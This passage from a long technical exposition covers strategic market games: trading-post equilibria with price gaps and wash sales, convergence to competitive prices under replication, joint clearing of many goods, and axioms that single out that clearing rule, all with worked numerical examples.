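These bids aren't an equilibrium, since the buyer would gain by moving a tenth of a unit of money. But there are equilibria with unequal prices. *Convergence to No Arbitrage Equilibria in Market Games* (Koutsougeras, 2002) gives a condition that every trader who is free to adjust offers and bids must satisfy. It relates the prices at any two posts to the amounts the other traders send there. This amounts to requiring that p(1 − q/Q)/(1 − b/B), the price of an extra unit once a trader allows for their effect on the price, is the same at both posts, though the prices themselves can differ.

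Let two farmers each own 7 units of the good and 13 of money, and let two merchants each own 1 unit of the good and 53 of money, with the same logarithmic utility as before. They trade like this:

| | Cheap post | Dear post |
|---|---|---|
| Each farmer offers | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Each farmer bids | nothing | 9 |
| Each merchant offers | 1 unit | nothing |
| Each merchant bids | 16 | 9 |
| Total good and money | 4 and 32 | 4 and 36 |
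| Price | 8 | 9 |

Selling an extra unit brings a farmer 8 × 3/4 = 6 at the cheap post and 9 × (1/2)/(3/4) = 6 at the expensive post. Buying an extra unit costs a merchant 8 × (3/4)/(1/2) = 12 at the cheap post and 9/(3/4) = 12 at the expensive post. Farmers finish with 5 units of the good and 30 of money, so they value an extra unit at 6. Merchants finish with 3 units and 36 of money, so they value it at 12. Nobody therefore has a reason to change their trades. For example, if one farmer moved her offer from the cheap post to the expensive one, the price there would fall from 9 to 7.2, and she would finish with 5.25 units of the good and only 25.6 of money.

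The price gap between posts depends on wash sales, in which a trader both offers and bids for the same good at one post. Without them, an extra unit earns a seller p(1 − q/Q), where q is the seller's offer and Q is the total offered at that post. Every seller would then need a larger share of the offers at the higher-priced post than at the lower-priced one, which is impossible because the shares add up to 1 at each post. In the example, the farmers each make half the offers at the higher-priced post, but they also bid there, so they lose less when the price falls. *Market Formation in Bilateral Oligopolies* rules out such wash sales and proves that, with two types of traders and two goods, the number of posts is irrelevant because every equilibrium is equivalent to one where everybody uses a single post.

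Koutsougeras shows that extra posts never remove an equilibrium, because traders can split their offers and bids among the posts in the same proportions and get the same result. Extra posts can add equilibria, and Gobillard finds that all the added outcomes have unequal prices and involve wash sales.

### When the gaps close

An outsider with very little to trade could profit from buying at 8 and selling at 9, since she would barely move either price. So gaps between posts should be small when there are many traders. Koutsougeras proves this by showing that the higher price is at most (1 + x)(1 + y) times the lower one, where x is a trader's bid at the cheaper post divided by the others' bids there, and y is the same trader's offer at the more expensive post divided by the others' offers there. This limit holds for every trader, including the smallest.

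A gap of 10% therefore requires every trader to make at least 4.65% of the bids at the cheap post or 4.65% of the offers at the dear post. At most 21 traders can have that share of the bids and at most 21 can have that share of the offers, so a gap of 10% is impossible with more than 42 traders. Koutsougeras's general formula is cruder but covers any number of posts. For a good with two prices, it limits the gap to about 6% with 100 traders and 0.6% with 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on what the traders like or own. However, it only shows that prices at the posts are nearly equal, and they need not be competitive if a few traders remain large.

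The proof assumes that traders are free to move their orders. Koutsougeras also gives an example with two large traders and a great many tiny ones, in which the price at one trading post is 24% below the price at the other. The tiny traders sell at the higher-priced post and buy at the lower-priced one. They would like to do more of both, but they have already offered all they own at the higher-priced post and have no bids there to move to the other. Gobillard argues that when goods trade for money, such limits can keep a gap from closing but can't open one, because money lets a trader into every post. He attributes the gap itself to traders who are large in a market. The two large traders in Koutsougeras's example fit this account, since both buy and sell at each post.

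In *Large Market Games, the Law of One Price, and Market Structure*, Toraubally found that price gaps can also persist when no such limit binds and the economy contains a continuum of small traders, so many that none affects a price. He drops the assumption that posts are free to use. In his model, some large traders own the posts and charge customers in proportion to the value of their net purchases or sales there. An outside agency sets the same rate for all posts trading a given good, and owners can't close their posts or turn anyone away.

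Suppose the charge is 5% and the prices at two posts are 1 and 1.105. A small trader who buys a unit at the lower price pays 1.05 with the charge, and if she sells it at the higher price, she receives about 1.05 after the charge. She therefore gains nothing from buying at one post to sell at the other. The large traders on the other side don't close the gap because their own orders would move the prices against them. Toraubally shows that this can happen even with infinitely many posts and infinitely many large traders. Under his condition for small traders, the higher price can be at most (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the lower one when the charge is c, so a 1% charge allows a gap of about 2%.

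## From a few traders to many: when prices become competitive

The two sellers and four buyers at the trading post reach a price of 9/7, although the competitive price is 1. Now suppose r copies of each of the six come to the same post, so that there are 2r sellers and 4r buyers. Economists call this replication. Supply and demand are r times as large at every price, so the competitive price is still 1 and each person's competitive trade stays the same. Since replication changes only the number of traders, any change in the price at the post must come from a change in market power.

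With k traders on one side of the post, each offers or bids (k − 1)/(2k − 1) of what they own. Each seller therefore offers (2r − 1)/(4r − 1) units, and each buyer bids (4r − 1)/(8r − 1) of his 0.5 units of money. In total the post receives Q = 2r(2r − 1)/(4r − 1) units of the good and B = 2r(4r − 1)/(8r − 1) units of money, so the price is

p = B/Q = (4r − 1)² / ((8r − 1)(2r − 1))

| Copies (r) | Traders | Offer per seller | Bid per buyer | Price | Seller's value of an extra unit | Buyer's value of an extra unit |
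|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.214 | 1.286 | 0.643 | 1.714 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.474 | 0.244 | 1.028 | 0.926 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.487 | 0.247 | 1.013 | 0.963 | 1.039 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.499 | 0.250 | 1.001 | 0.996 | 1.004 |

For large r, the price exceeds 1 by about 1/(8r). Sellers hold back about 1/(4r) of their competitive offer, which raises the price, and buyers hold back about 1/(8r) of their competitive bid, which cancels half of that increase.

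The last two columns are a better guide to market power than the price. In the symmetric market, with equal numbers on both sides and equal stocks, the price was 1 from the start and only the amounts traded were wrong. Replication corrects those amounts.

As the number of traders grows, the waste shrinks faster than the price gap. We measure each trader's gain or loss relative to the competitive outcome as the change in wealth that would have had the same effect at a price of 1. With six traders, the sellers gain 0.138 in total and the buyers lose 0.254, so the waste is 0.116, or about 3% of the 4 units of wealth in the economy. With 60 traders, the sellers gain 0.126 in total and the buyers lose 0.134, so the waste is about 0.02% of total wealth. The sellers' total gain is nearly as large as before, but it is now split among twenty sellers.

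### The replication theorem

The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. In 1978 Dubey and Shubik proved that as an economy with trading posts is replicated, its equilibria approach competitive ones. They assumed a fixed set of trader types with concave utility (each extra unit adds no more than the one before) and considered equilibria where all copies of a type act alike.

The proof starts by bounding each trader's share of the market. If there are r copies of every trader and they all act alike, nobody makes more than 1/r of the bids or offers at any post. An extra unit costs or earns a trader p(1 − q/Q)/(1 − b/B), where p is the market price and q/Q and b/B are the trader's shares of the offers and bids. This amount must therefore lie between (1 − 1/r)p and p/(1 − 1/r). With ten copies it is within about 11% of the market price, and with a hundred it is within about 1%. The bound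 holds for any tastes and any pattern of wash sales.

As r grows, prices stay bounded away from zero and infinity, by the same argument that keeps them between 1/D and D when an outside agency seeds the posts. The average bundle of each type is also bounded, because these averages, added across types, can't exceed what one trader of each type owns in total. Any sequence of ever larger economies therefore has a subsequence along which prices and average bundles converge.

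At those limits, each trader can buy or sell slightly more at exactly the market price but wouldn't gain from doing so. With concave utility, a larger trade at that price wouldn't help either, so each trader has the best bundle they can afford. The markets also clear, because each trading post pays out exactly what it takes in, so each limit is a competitive equilibrium.

One step fails for a trader who has already bid all their money, because they may want to buy more at the market price but be unable to. The theorem therefore assumes that traders have enough money. Sahi and Yao proved a similar theorem in 1989 for a system that clears all goods at once.

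Ghosal and Tonin, in *Noncooperative oligopoly in economies with infinitely many commodities and traders*, extended the result to economies with infinitely many goods. Dubey and Shubik's lower bound on prices shrinks to zero as the number of goods rises, so Ghosal and Tonin built a new bound from how much each trader values their own good relative to money. They also give an economy with two traders of each type where the only equilibrium is no trade, although each good is worth twice as much to its buyers as to its sellers. By Dickson and Hartley's reasoning, trade with k traders on each side requires the ratio of the sellers' value to the buyers', here 1/2, to be below (1 − 1/k)². This rules out trade with three traders of each type (4/9) but allows it with four (9/16), so replicating the economy can open a trading post as well as improve its price.

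Adding traders also narrows the range of outcomes that wash sales create. With two farmers and two merchants, each farmer sells 0.33 units without wash sales and 0.81 with the largest ones, compared with 1 unit under competition. With twenty of each, the figures are 0.95 and 0.98.

The theorem doesn't rule out a no-trade equilibrium, which exists at every r and remains no trade in the limit. If the economy has several competitive equilibria, the theorem doesn't determine which of them the trading-post equilibria approach, or whether each is the limit of some sequence. It also adds the assumption that identical traders behave identically, which is convenient for the proof.

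### Large economies that are not copies

Real economies don't grow by adding exact copies of their existing traders, and *Approximate Efficiency of Non-Walrasian Nash Equilibria* (1978), by Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, doesn't assume that they do. Its traders bid in a unit of account and face a penalty if they spend more than they earn, so nobody is short of money at the start.

They call an allocation ε-efficient if nobody could make everyone as well off using only a fraction 1 − ε of the goods. They prove that every equilibrium with all posts open is ε-efficient once the economy has enough traders. The number needed depends on ε, the largest amount anyone owns and the average amount of each good per person, but not on tastes.

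Suppose there is one good besides money, and a million traders of equal wealth. At most 100 of them can make 1% or more of the bids, and at most 100 can make 1% or more of the offers. For the other 999,800 or more, the price of an extra unit is within about 1% of the market price, so at market prices any bundle they like as much as their own costs at least 99% of what they own. The big traders hold at most 0.02% of total wealth. Any allocation that everybody likes as much as the market outcome must therefore cost at least 98.98% of total wealth, so the waste is at most just over 1%.

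This result is in some ways stronger than the replication theorem, because it covers equilibria where identical people act differently and applies to a single economy of a given size as well as in the limit. But it bounds only the waste, so it doesn't guarantee that the price is near any competitive price of that economy. In 1981 Postlewaite and Schmeidler showed that such an equilibrium is exactly competitive for a slightly different economy.

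### Which trading rules become competitive

The convergence might be specific to the trading post, which sets prices by dividing money by goods. In *Efficiency properties of strategies market games* (1980), Pradeep Dubey, Andreu Mas-Colell and Martin Shubik looked for general properties of a trading rule that make every Nash equilibrium competitive when there is a continuum of traders. Besides technical conditions, they needed anonymity, which means that traders' names don't matter, and aggregation, which means that what a trader receives depends only on their own action and the average action of all traders.

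To see how these two properties produce a price, suppose Ann bids one more unit of money and Bob bids one less. The average bid is the same, so by aggregation nobody else's trade changes, and Ann must gain the goods that Bob loses. By anonymity, the same rule converts both their bids into goods. An extra unit of money must therefore buy the same amount whether a trader has already bid 1 or 50, which rules out quantity discounts. Each trader faces a constant price that depends only on the average action.

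With a continuum of traders, no single trader can change the average, so none can change the price. Each trader therefore chooses the best bundle at that price, provided the rule lets them trade freely in any direction, which the technical conditions ensure.

With a finite number of traders, Ann's bid is part of the average and moves the price, so the same properties don't guarantee efficiency. The trading post has both properties, because its price B/Q equals the average bid divided by the average offer. But its six traders still waste 3% of their wealth.

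The technical conditions include continuity, which the trading post satisfies only while it is open. If nobody comes, there is no price, and staying away remains an equilibrium even with a continuum of traders. Markets with limit orders lack aggregation, because what a trader gets depends on the individual price limits the others set, not only on their average. So we can't use the axioms to determine whether those markets become competitive.

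### Competitive equilibrium from Nash's theorem

Arrow and Debreu's existence proof needed an extension of Nash's theorem and a player who chooses prices. Dubey and John Geanakoplos avoided both in *From Nash to Walras via Shapley-Shubik* (2003), which derives existence directly from Nash's theorem using a variant of the trading-post game. They circulated a first version in 1989 as *Existence of Walras Equilibrium Without a Price Player of Generalized Game*.

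Leonid Hurwicz, Schmeidler, Dubey himself and others had already designed games whose Nash equilibria coincide exactly with competitive equilibria. But they used the existence of competitive equilibrium to show that their games had equilibria, so their results could not prove that competitive equilibrium exists.

The example with six traders shows how a proof can go in the other direction. If an outside agency puts ε of money and ε of the good into the post, as before, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium for each number of copies r. As ε shrinks to zero and r grows without limit, the offers approach 1/2, the bids approach 1/4 and the price approaches 1. These limits are the competitive equilibrium, which we have reached without setting supply equal to demand.

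The limit is also an equilibrium of the original, small economy, so the large economies are only a tool for finding it. Since copies of the same trader act alike, the limiting bundles of one copy of each trader add up to what those traders own. Each bundle is also the best its owner can afford.

Arrow and Debreu assume that traders take prices as given, and they add a price player to make the markets clear. In the trading-post model, the rules ensure that markets clear, and traders come to take prices as given as their number grows. The trading-post model has the advantage that, with any finite number of traders, it is a game people could play.

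### When some traders stay large

The result depends on replication multiplying both sides of the market at once. Suppose the two sellers stay as they are while each of the four buyers splits into ten, each with a tenth of the original buyer's money. The sellers still offer 2/3 of a unit in total, but the buyers have lost most of their market power and bid 0.987 in total instead of 0.857. The price rises from 1.29 to 1.48 and approaches 1.5 as the buyers become a continuum. With 42 traders, the price is further from the competitive one than it was with six. In the limit, each seller's gain over the competitive outcome rises from 7% to 15% of her wealth, and each buyer's loss rises from 13% to 18%.

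Even infinitely many large traders may not make prices competitive, because adding ever smaller traders doesn't make the largest ones small. *Noncooperative Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal, 2012) gives an example. Two large traders own all of good 1 and some of good 2. Infinitely many other large traders, each half the size of the one before, and a continuum of small traders own only good 2. Everybody wants some of both goods, so at least one of the two owners of good 1 must be a net seller of it. That trader's share of the offers of good 1 exceeds their share of the bids, so selling an extra unit earns them less than the market price, and the outcome can't be competitive.

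Dividing the large traders does work. Busetto, Codognato and Ghosal replace each large trader with n copies, each with 1/n of the weight, and leave the small traders unchanged. As n grows, the equilibrium allocations approach a competitive allocation of the original economy. Cournot did something similar in 1838 when he increased the number of sellers facing a fixed demand curve, but here no trader is assumed to take prices as given.

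*Existence and Optimality of Cournot-Nash Equilibria in a Bilateral Oligopoly* (2018), by Busetto, Codognato and three colleagues, shows that when some traders stay large, an equilibrium allocation is Pareto efficient if and only if it is competitive. The result covers two goods, with each trader starting with only one of them. In this setting, large traders can't use market power to reach an efficient outcome that is better for them than the competitive one.

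An equilibrium allocation is competitive exactly when it is efficient. Competitive allocations are efficient by a standard result. Conversely, suppose an equilibrium allocation is efficient. Then there is some price at which nobody would want to swap their final bundle for another of equal value, and each trader who holds both goods values the good at that price. Small traders can't move the market price, so those who hold both goods also value the good at the market price, and the two prices must be equal. Everybody traded at the market price, so each trader's final bundle is worth exactly as much as what they started with. It is also the best they could have bought, so the allocation is competitive.

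The proof depends on some small traders who always want a little of both goods, because they link the two prices. It also shows that the allocation is efficient only if every large trader ends up with none of one good. A large trader who ends up with both goods values a good at the marginal revenue or marginal cost they face, which differs from the price.

Prices can be competitive even when two sellers each have half the market. For example, suppose two large sellers own 1 unit each, with utility α × good + money, and a continuum of small buyers with logarithmic utility own 2 units of money in total. The buyers bid half their money, so B = 1. If both sellers offer everything, the price is 1/2 and each seller's marginal revenue is 1/4. When α is below 1/4, both do offer everything, because a seller who restricted sales would value the goods she kept at less than the revenue she lost. The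 resulting price of 1/2 is also the competitive price. When α is 0.4, each seller offers only 0.625 units and the price is 0.8, although the competitive price is still 1/2.

In 1990 Dubey and Jonathan Rogawski proved that with finitely many traders, equilibria of such games are inefficient except in rare cases that a slight change in tastes would eliminate. Busetto and colleagues left open whether this result holds in their two-good setting. The example suggests it doesn't, since every α below 1/4 leads to the same efficient outcome.

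### Groups that open their own posts

So far, each trader has acted alone. All six could do better by coordinating. If each seller offers 0.45 units and each buyer bids 0.27, the price is 1.2. Sellers finish with 0.55 of the good and 0.54 of money, buyers finish with 0.225 and 0.23, and all six prefer this to the equilibrium. But the agreement won't hold by itself, because if the others keep to it, a seller does best to cut her offer to about 0.36.

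Koutsougeras and Ziros (2006), in *A three way equivalence*, let any group of traders set up its own trading posts and keep everybody else out. They assume a continuum of traders who own some of every good and bid in a unit of account. They prove that an allocation is competitive exactly when no group could make all its members better off by using its own posts.

This result relies heavily on an older theorem about the core, the set of allocations that no group can improve on by trading its own endowments in any way it likes. Robert Aumann proved in 1964 that with a continuum of traders, the core and the set of competitive allocations are the same. Koutsougeras and Ziros add that groups restricted to trading posts can improve on every allocation that unrestricted groups can.

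Suppose a group could improve on some outcome by an arbitrary exchange among its members. If a single price supports that exchange, the group can carry it out at its own trading posts. If not, Koutsougeras and Ziros show that there is a price at which the group's posts clear while some members trade and the rest buy back what they brought. The members who trade do at least as well as in the arbitrary exchange. The others don't affect the price, so they can leave, and the smaller group that remains is better off than under the original outcome.

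The original group may therefore be unable to carry out its plan, and a smaller group overturns the outcome instead. But the smaller group's trades are a Nash equilibrium at its posts. With a continuum of traders, nobody can gain by cutting an offer, so the agreement that failed among the six holds.

An outcome without trade passes the test only if the endowments were already efficient. Otherwise, some group of traders would open a trading post. Koutsougeras and Ziros conclude that closed markets result from a lack of coordination, which fits the examples in which nobody gains by coming to a market alone.

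The main difficulty is explaining how a group forms. Koutsougeras and Ziros suggest that somebody announces prices, and that everyone who would gain by trading at those prices joins in. They don't model this step, and the announcer is close to the auctioneer that the trading post was meant to replace. A merchant who opens a shop might announce the prices, but he would want a profit, which the model doesn't include. Groups must also be able to exclude outsiders, which is easier for a private exchange than for a street market.

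### A larger economy is not a later one

Each row of the price table describes a separate economy in which people trade once, and everyone correctly anticipates the total offers and bids. The number of copies, r, measures the economy's size. The price falls from 1.29 towards 1 across economies of increasing size, not over time within one economy. The theorems do not cover how an economy grows or how its traders move from one equilibrium to another.

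A larger market makes equilibrium easier to reach in one respect, because traders lose less from mistakes about their market power. Suppose one seller ignores her effect on the price and offers 1/2, while everyone else plays the equilibrium. She loses the equivalent of about 5% of both goods when there are six traders, but only about 0.03% when there are 60. Traders in large markets can therefore ignore their market power and do nearly as well as if they had worked it out.

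Traders must still anticipate the price, and replication doesn't help with that. Suppose a second set of six traders joins the first. The equilibrium price for twelve is 49/45, or about 1.09. If the newcomers make the equilibrium offers and bids for twelve traders while the original six keep their old ones, the price is 1.175. The original sellers would now do better to offer more, and the original buyers to bid more, but the theorems don't establish whether they would discover this or how many rounds of trade it would take.

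## Clearing all goods at once: why the price rule is unique

When trading posts use money, the prices of any two goods determine the rate between them. If an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 1, an apple is worth two pears. Without money, people would have to swap goods directly, perhaps at a separate post for each pair, and ten goods would need 45 posts instead of nine. Active equilibria exist in such an economy too, but Amir and colleagues found that the rates at different posts can be inconsistent.

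Suppose there are three goods, and let b12 be the total amount of good 1 that traders offer for good 2, and so on. The offers are b12 = 2, b13 = 1, b21 = 1, b23 = 1, b31 = 3 and b32 = 2. At the post for goods 1 and 2, traders exchange two units of good 1 for one unit of good 2, so a unit of good 1 buys half a unit of good 2. At the post for goods 2 and 3, a unit of good 2 buys two units of good 3. A unit of good 1 therefore buys one unit of good 3 when traded through good 2, but three units when traded directly at the post for goods 1 and 3.

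Amir and colleagues show that inconsistent rates like these can survive in equilibrium, even with a continuum of traders, because everyone trades at the same moment and can offer only what they owned at the start. If traders could trade in sequence, they could exchange 1 unit of good 1 for 3 units of good 3, those for 1.5 units of good 2, and those for 3 units of good 1, as long as the amounts were too small to move the rates.

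In one of their examples, three types of specialist each own 3 units of a different good. Owners of good 1 mainly want good 2, owners of good 2 mainly want good 3, and owners of good 3 mainly want good 1. A fourth type owns 1 unit of each good. In equilibrium, each specialist pays 2 units for 1 unit of the good they want, and the fourth type sells everything and doubles its holdings of all three goods. At competitive prices, the goods would trade one for one. Owners of good 1 would do better to buy good 3 and spend it on good 2, but they don't receive any good 3 until trading is over. The fourth type can't exploit the rates further because it has nothing left to sell. Whenever equilibrium rates around a loop of three goods are inconsistent, every trader must have offered all they own of at least one of the three.

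The problem also arises when everyone starts with some of every good. In a second example, each trader owns 16 units of one good and 1 unit of each of the others, and mainly wants one of those others. Competitive trade would leave each trader with 16 units of their favourite good and 1 of each of the others. In the equilibrium with separate posts, they end up with 8 of their favourite, 8 of a good they care little about and 2 of the good they started with 16 of. They would be equally happy with 63% of the competitive bundle.

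### One set of prices for every exchange

Sahi and Yao (1989), in *The Non-Cooperative Equilibria of a Trading Economy with Complete Markets*, analysed a rule that Shapley had proposed, in which one clearing house handles all trades together. It has a window for each good, and traders send to the window for good j whatever they are willing to give up for it. The operator then chooses prices so that, for every good, the value of everything offered for it equals the value of the amount of it on offer. With m goods, the condition for good j is

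p1·b1j + p2·b2j + … + pm·bmj = pj × (total amount of good j on offer)

A trader who offers a units of good i for good j receives a × pi/pj units of good j. With only two goods, the condition becomes p1·b12 = p2·b21, the trading-post formula of money divided by quantity.

For the three goods, the conditions are

- good 1: p2 + 3p3 = 3p1
- good 2: 2p1 + 2p3 = 2p2
- good 3: p1 + p2 = 5p3

Adding the first two equations gives the third, so the equations determine only the ratios between prices. The second is p2 = p1 + p3. Substituting this into the third gives p1 = 2p3, so p2 = 3p3 and the ratio p1 : p2 : p3 is 2 : 3 : 1.

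The table compares what each group of offers earns.

| Offer | Received at separate posts | Received under joint clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of good 1 for good 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 of good 1 for good 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 of good 2 for good 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 of good 2 for good 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of good 3 for good 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 of good 3 for good 2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Traders receive the same totals under both rules: 3 units of good 1, 2 of good 2 and 5 of good 3. But joint clearing doesn't require the two sides of each pair to balance. At prices of 2 : 3 : 1, traders offer good 1 worth 4 for good 2, but good 2 worth only 3 for good 1. The value of good 2 offered for good 3 is also 1 more than the value offered in return, and so is the value of good 3 offered for good 1. Each good therefore has an excess of 1 in one pair and a shortfall of 1 in another, so all three goods clear.

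Joint clearing can therefore work even when no two traders could make a deal. Suppose the only offers are 2 units of good 1 for good 2, 1 unit of good 2 for good 3, and 3 units of good 3 for good 1. If each pair of goods had its own trading post, every post would have offers on only one side. The clearing house sets prices of 3 : 6 : 2, so each offer is worth 6 and all the traders receive the goods they asked for.

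### A formula for the prices

We can also write the prices down without solving equations. For each good other than good 1, pick one offer leading out of it, so that following the picks from any good always ends at good 1. Mathematicians call such a set of picks a spanning tree rooted at good 1. Multiply the amounts offered along the tree, and add up the products for all such trees. The total is the price of good 1:

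- p1 = b21·b31 + b23·b31 + b21·b32 = 3 + 3 + 2 = 8
- p2 = b12·b32 + b13·b32 + b12·b31 = 4 + 2 + 6 = 12
- p3 = b13·b23 + b12·b23 + b13·b21 = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4

These are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1, as before. The formula is much older than the trading rule. It is a form of the Markov chain tree theorem, which *Codes and Noncommutative Stochastic Matrices* (2008) traces, through the statistician Persi Diaconis, to the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff.

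The formula shows how traders have market power under joint clearing. Every tree rooted at good 2 or good 3 contains exactly one offer of good 1, and trees rooted at good 1 contain none. Extra offers of good 1 therefore leave p1 at 8 and raise the other two prices. If b12 rises from 2 to 3, the prices become 8 : 17 : 5. The value of good 2 rises from 3 to 3.4 units of good 3, although nobody changed an offer between those two goods. In *Price-mediated trade with quantity signals*, Dubey and Sahi (2003) prove in general that offering more of a good raises the price of every other good relative to it.

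### When the prices exist

Suppose a coin moves from good to good with probabilities proportional to traders' offers. Traders offer 2/3 of good 1 for good 2 and 1/3 for good 3, so the coin moves from good 1 to those goods with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. In the long run, it spends 6/17 of its time on good 1, 6/17 on good 2 and 5/17 on good 3. These are the goods' shares of the total value on offer. Dividing them by the amounts on offer, 3, 2 and 5, gives the price ratio 2 : 3 : 1 again.

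If offers lead from good 1 to good 3 but no chain of offers leads back, the coin eventually leaves good 1 and never returns. Its long-run share of time there is zero, so the price of good 1 would have to be zero. Sahi and Yao use this reasoning in a lemma to show that positive clearing prices exist exactly when the goods fall into separate groups, with no offers between groups and a chain of offers from every good to every other within each group. The prices are unique up to scale exactly when there is only one group. With two or more groups, the rate between goods in different groups is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect what anyone receives because nobody trades across groups. If no clearing prices exist, everyone gets their goods back.

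### Equilibrium under joint clearing

Sahi and Yao prove that an active equilibrium exists under joint clearing. They assume that at least two traders own some of every good, have smooth preferences, and would rather keep what they started with than accept a bundle missing at least one good. As in the earlier proofs, they start by supposing that an outside agency adds a small amount of every good to every window.

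A trader's final bundle depends on her own offers only through the prices they bring about. If she can bring about either of two sets of prices, she can also bring about their geometric mean, taken good by good, which gives her at least the average of the two bundles. With concave utility, she therefore has a single best bundle, and the offers that lead to it form a convex set, as Kakutani's theorem requires to establish an equilibrium.

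As the agency's amounts shrink to zero, the links between goods might break. Sahi and Yao show that a trader who owns some of every good always has a best reply that keeps the goods connected. For any division of the goods into two groups, she offers at least a fixed amount from one group in exchange for goods in the other. Prices also stay bounded away from zero, for much the same reason as at trading posts. In the limit, the goods are still connected and their prices are positive, so the equilibrium is active.

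As the economy is replicated, these equilibria approach competitive ones, even without Dubey and Shubik's assumption that traders have enough money. A trader can offer any good for any other at consistent prices, so she can get any bundle she can afford in one round. With a continuum of traders, every competitive equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium under joint clearing, including the one-for-one swaps that the specialists failed to reach at separate posts. Sahi and Yao left open whether every competitive equilibrium is the limit of equilibria of the finite games.

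### Private money

Under Shapley's rule, someone who owns all the goods in a ten-good market has 90 possible offers to consider. Sorin (1996), in *Strategic Market Games with Exchange Rates*, proposed a simpler version with one post per good. Each trader brings goods to sell and bids for other goods in notes that she prints herself, in any quantity. The operator sets the prices and the values of all the notes together, so that each post clears and each trader spends exactly what she earns.

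Suppose Ann brings 2 loaves and bids 100 of her notes for wine, while Bob brings 1 bottle and bids 5 of his notes for bread. Ann gets the bottle, Bob gets the loaves, and a bottle is worth two loaves. If Ann prints 200 notes instead, each is worth half as much and nothing else changes. If there are more goods, only the proportions of her bids matter. In effect, she decides how to divide an income she doesn't yet know. Nobody can default, so the rules need no penalties.

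Sorin's game is a version of Shapley's in which each trader must send the same mix of goods to every window and can vary only the amounts. Sorin adapts Sahi and Yao's proofs to show that the game has an active equilibrium where everyone puts their whole stock up for sale, and that such equilibria become competitive under replication. There may also be active equilibria where traders hold back part of their stock, and these may lead to different trades.

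### Only one rule meets four conditions

Joint clearing is only one of infinitely many ways an operator could divide up the goods. In *Money as Minimal Complexity*, Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015) start from a list of permitted exchanges, such as good 1 for good 2, that lets people turn any good into any other, if necessary in several steps. Each offer names one exchange on the list and earns only the good it asks for. The operator must hand out everything he has received, but his rule for dividing it needn't mention prices. Dubey and colleagues prove that, when every permitted exchange attracts offers, the only rule that satisfies four conditions is joint clearing, with zeros for the exchanges that aren't on the list.

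Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik had already used anonymity and aggregation in their 1980 axioms. Without anonymity, the operator could give friends more than strangers for the same offer.

Aggregation here means that if a trader splits her offer between two names, nobody else's receipts change. Dividing each good equally among the people asking for it would break this condition, since a buyer could get a second share by sending his brother with half of his offer. Under equal division, traders would also need to know who had offered what, whereas under aggregation they need only the totals. The condition doesn't remove market power, because two traders can still gain by coordinating their offers.

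Invariance means the outcome doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If the operator counted units of whatever people sent, someone with a kilo of sand could raise her share by reporting it as a thousand grams.

Non-dissipation means that trading never leaves anyone with less of some goods and no more of any other. Separate posts for each pair of goods satisfy the other three conditions but fail this one. Suppose one of the traders in the three-good example offers 0.6 units of good 1 for good 2, 0.4 of good 2 for good 3, and 1 of good 3 for good 1. At separate posts, she gets back 0.33 of good 1, 0.3 of good 2 and 0.8 of good 3, so she ends up with less of all three. Under joint clearing, she gets 0.5, 0.4 and 1.2, which is worth exactly as much as what she offered.

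The uniqueness proof has three steps. First, anonymity and aggregation require every unit of good 1 offered for good 2 to earn the same amount, whoever offers it. Second, non-dissipation requires the exchange rates around any loop of trades to multiply to 1, which means they are ratios of prices. If the product were less than 1, a trader could go round the loop and lose, and if it were more than 1, a trader could gain at the others' expense, because the operator hands out exactly what he receives. Third, everything offered must go to somebody, so the value of what people offer for each good must equal the value of that good on offer. This joint clearing condition has only one solution.

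These steps don't use invariance. Dubey and colleagues use it in their proof to show that rates stay the same when everyone scales up their offers, but the other three conditions already imply this when each offer asks for a single good.

If the list allows only exchanges with money, the unique rule is the trading post. Other lists lie between the trading posts and Shapley's windows. Dubey and Sahi give the foreign exchange market as an example, because trade doesn't all go through one currency, yet some pairs of currencies don't trade directly. Sahi and Yao's existence proof doesn't carry over to every such list. Dubey and Sahi found that when there are four goods and all pairs but one can be exchanged directly, a trader may be able to bring about two sets of prices but not the prices between them. Computer trials suggested that the set of bundles she can attain still has the shape the proof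 needs, but this was unproved in 2003.

### Prices as a result

Dubey and Sahi characterised the same family of rules in 2003, but they assumed that each rule produces prices, that each trader receives goods worth what she offered, and that what she receives depends only on her own offer and the prices. *Money as Minimal Complexity* derives these properties from non-dissipation.

*Graphical Exchange Mechanisms* (2015), the companion paper by Dubey, Sahi and Shubik, derives prices from weaker assumptions. Traders attach labels to their offers, the labels have no fixed meaning, and an offer may earn a bundle of several goods. A fifth condition, flexibility, requires that if some label on good 1 earns good 2 as part of a bundle, another label earns good 2 alone. Without it, a trader who wanted only good 2 might have to take good 3 as well. If the five conditions hold and traders can turn any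 good into any other, then for any offers there is exactly one set of relative prices at which each trader receives goods worth what she gave.

In this wider setting, the prices are unique but the rule isn't. A label on good 1 could mean "a third for good 2 and the rest for good 3" or any other split, and each split gives a different rule that satisfies all five conditions. The companion paper gets back to rules with one label for each exchange by adding a preference for simplicity, which its argument for money also relies on.

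### One price and one rule, but many equilibria

For given offers, joint clearing therefore produces only one set of relative prices, provided that chains of offers connect all the goods. For a given list of permitted exchanges, it is also the only rule that satisfies the conditions. But there are 18 possible lists for three goods and 1,606 for four, and the choice of list affects prices. If exchanges between goods 1 and 2 were not allowed and the other offers stayed the same, the prices would be 3 : 2 : 1 instead of 2 : 3 : 1. In practice, traders would change their offers too.

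Neither result makes the equilibrium unique, because offers depend on what traders expect from each other. The conditions don't involve tastes or endowments, so they can't determine which offers people will make. With two goods, joint clearing is the same as the trading post, where the two farmers and two merchants have a different equilibrium for every size of their wash sales. With a continuum of traders, an economy with three competitive equilibria has at least three active Nash equilibria under joint clearing.

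A unique rule also does not guarantee a competitive price. The six traders exchange only one good and money, so the trading post is the only rule that satisfies the conditions for them. Under it, they either do not trade or trade at a price of 9/7, while the competitive price is 1.

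## Money: why one medium of exchange, and what happens when it is scarce

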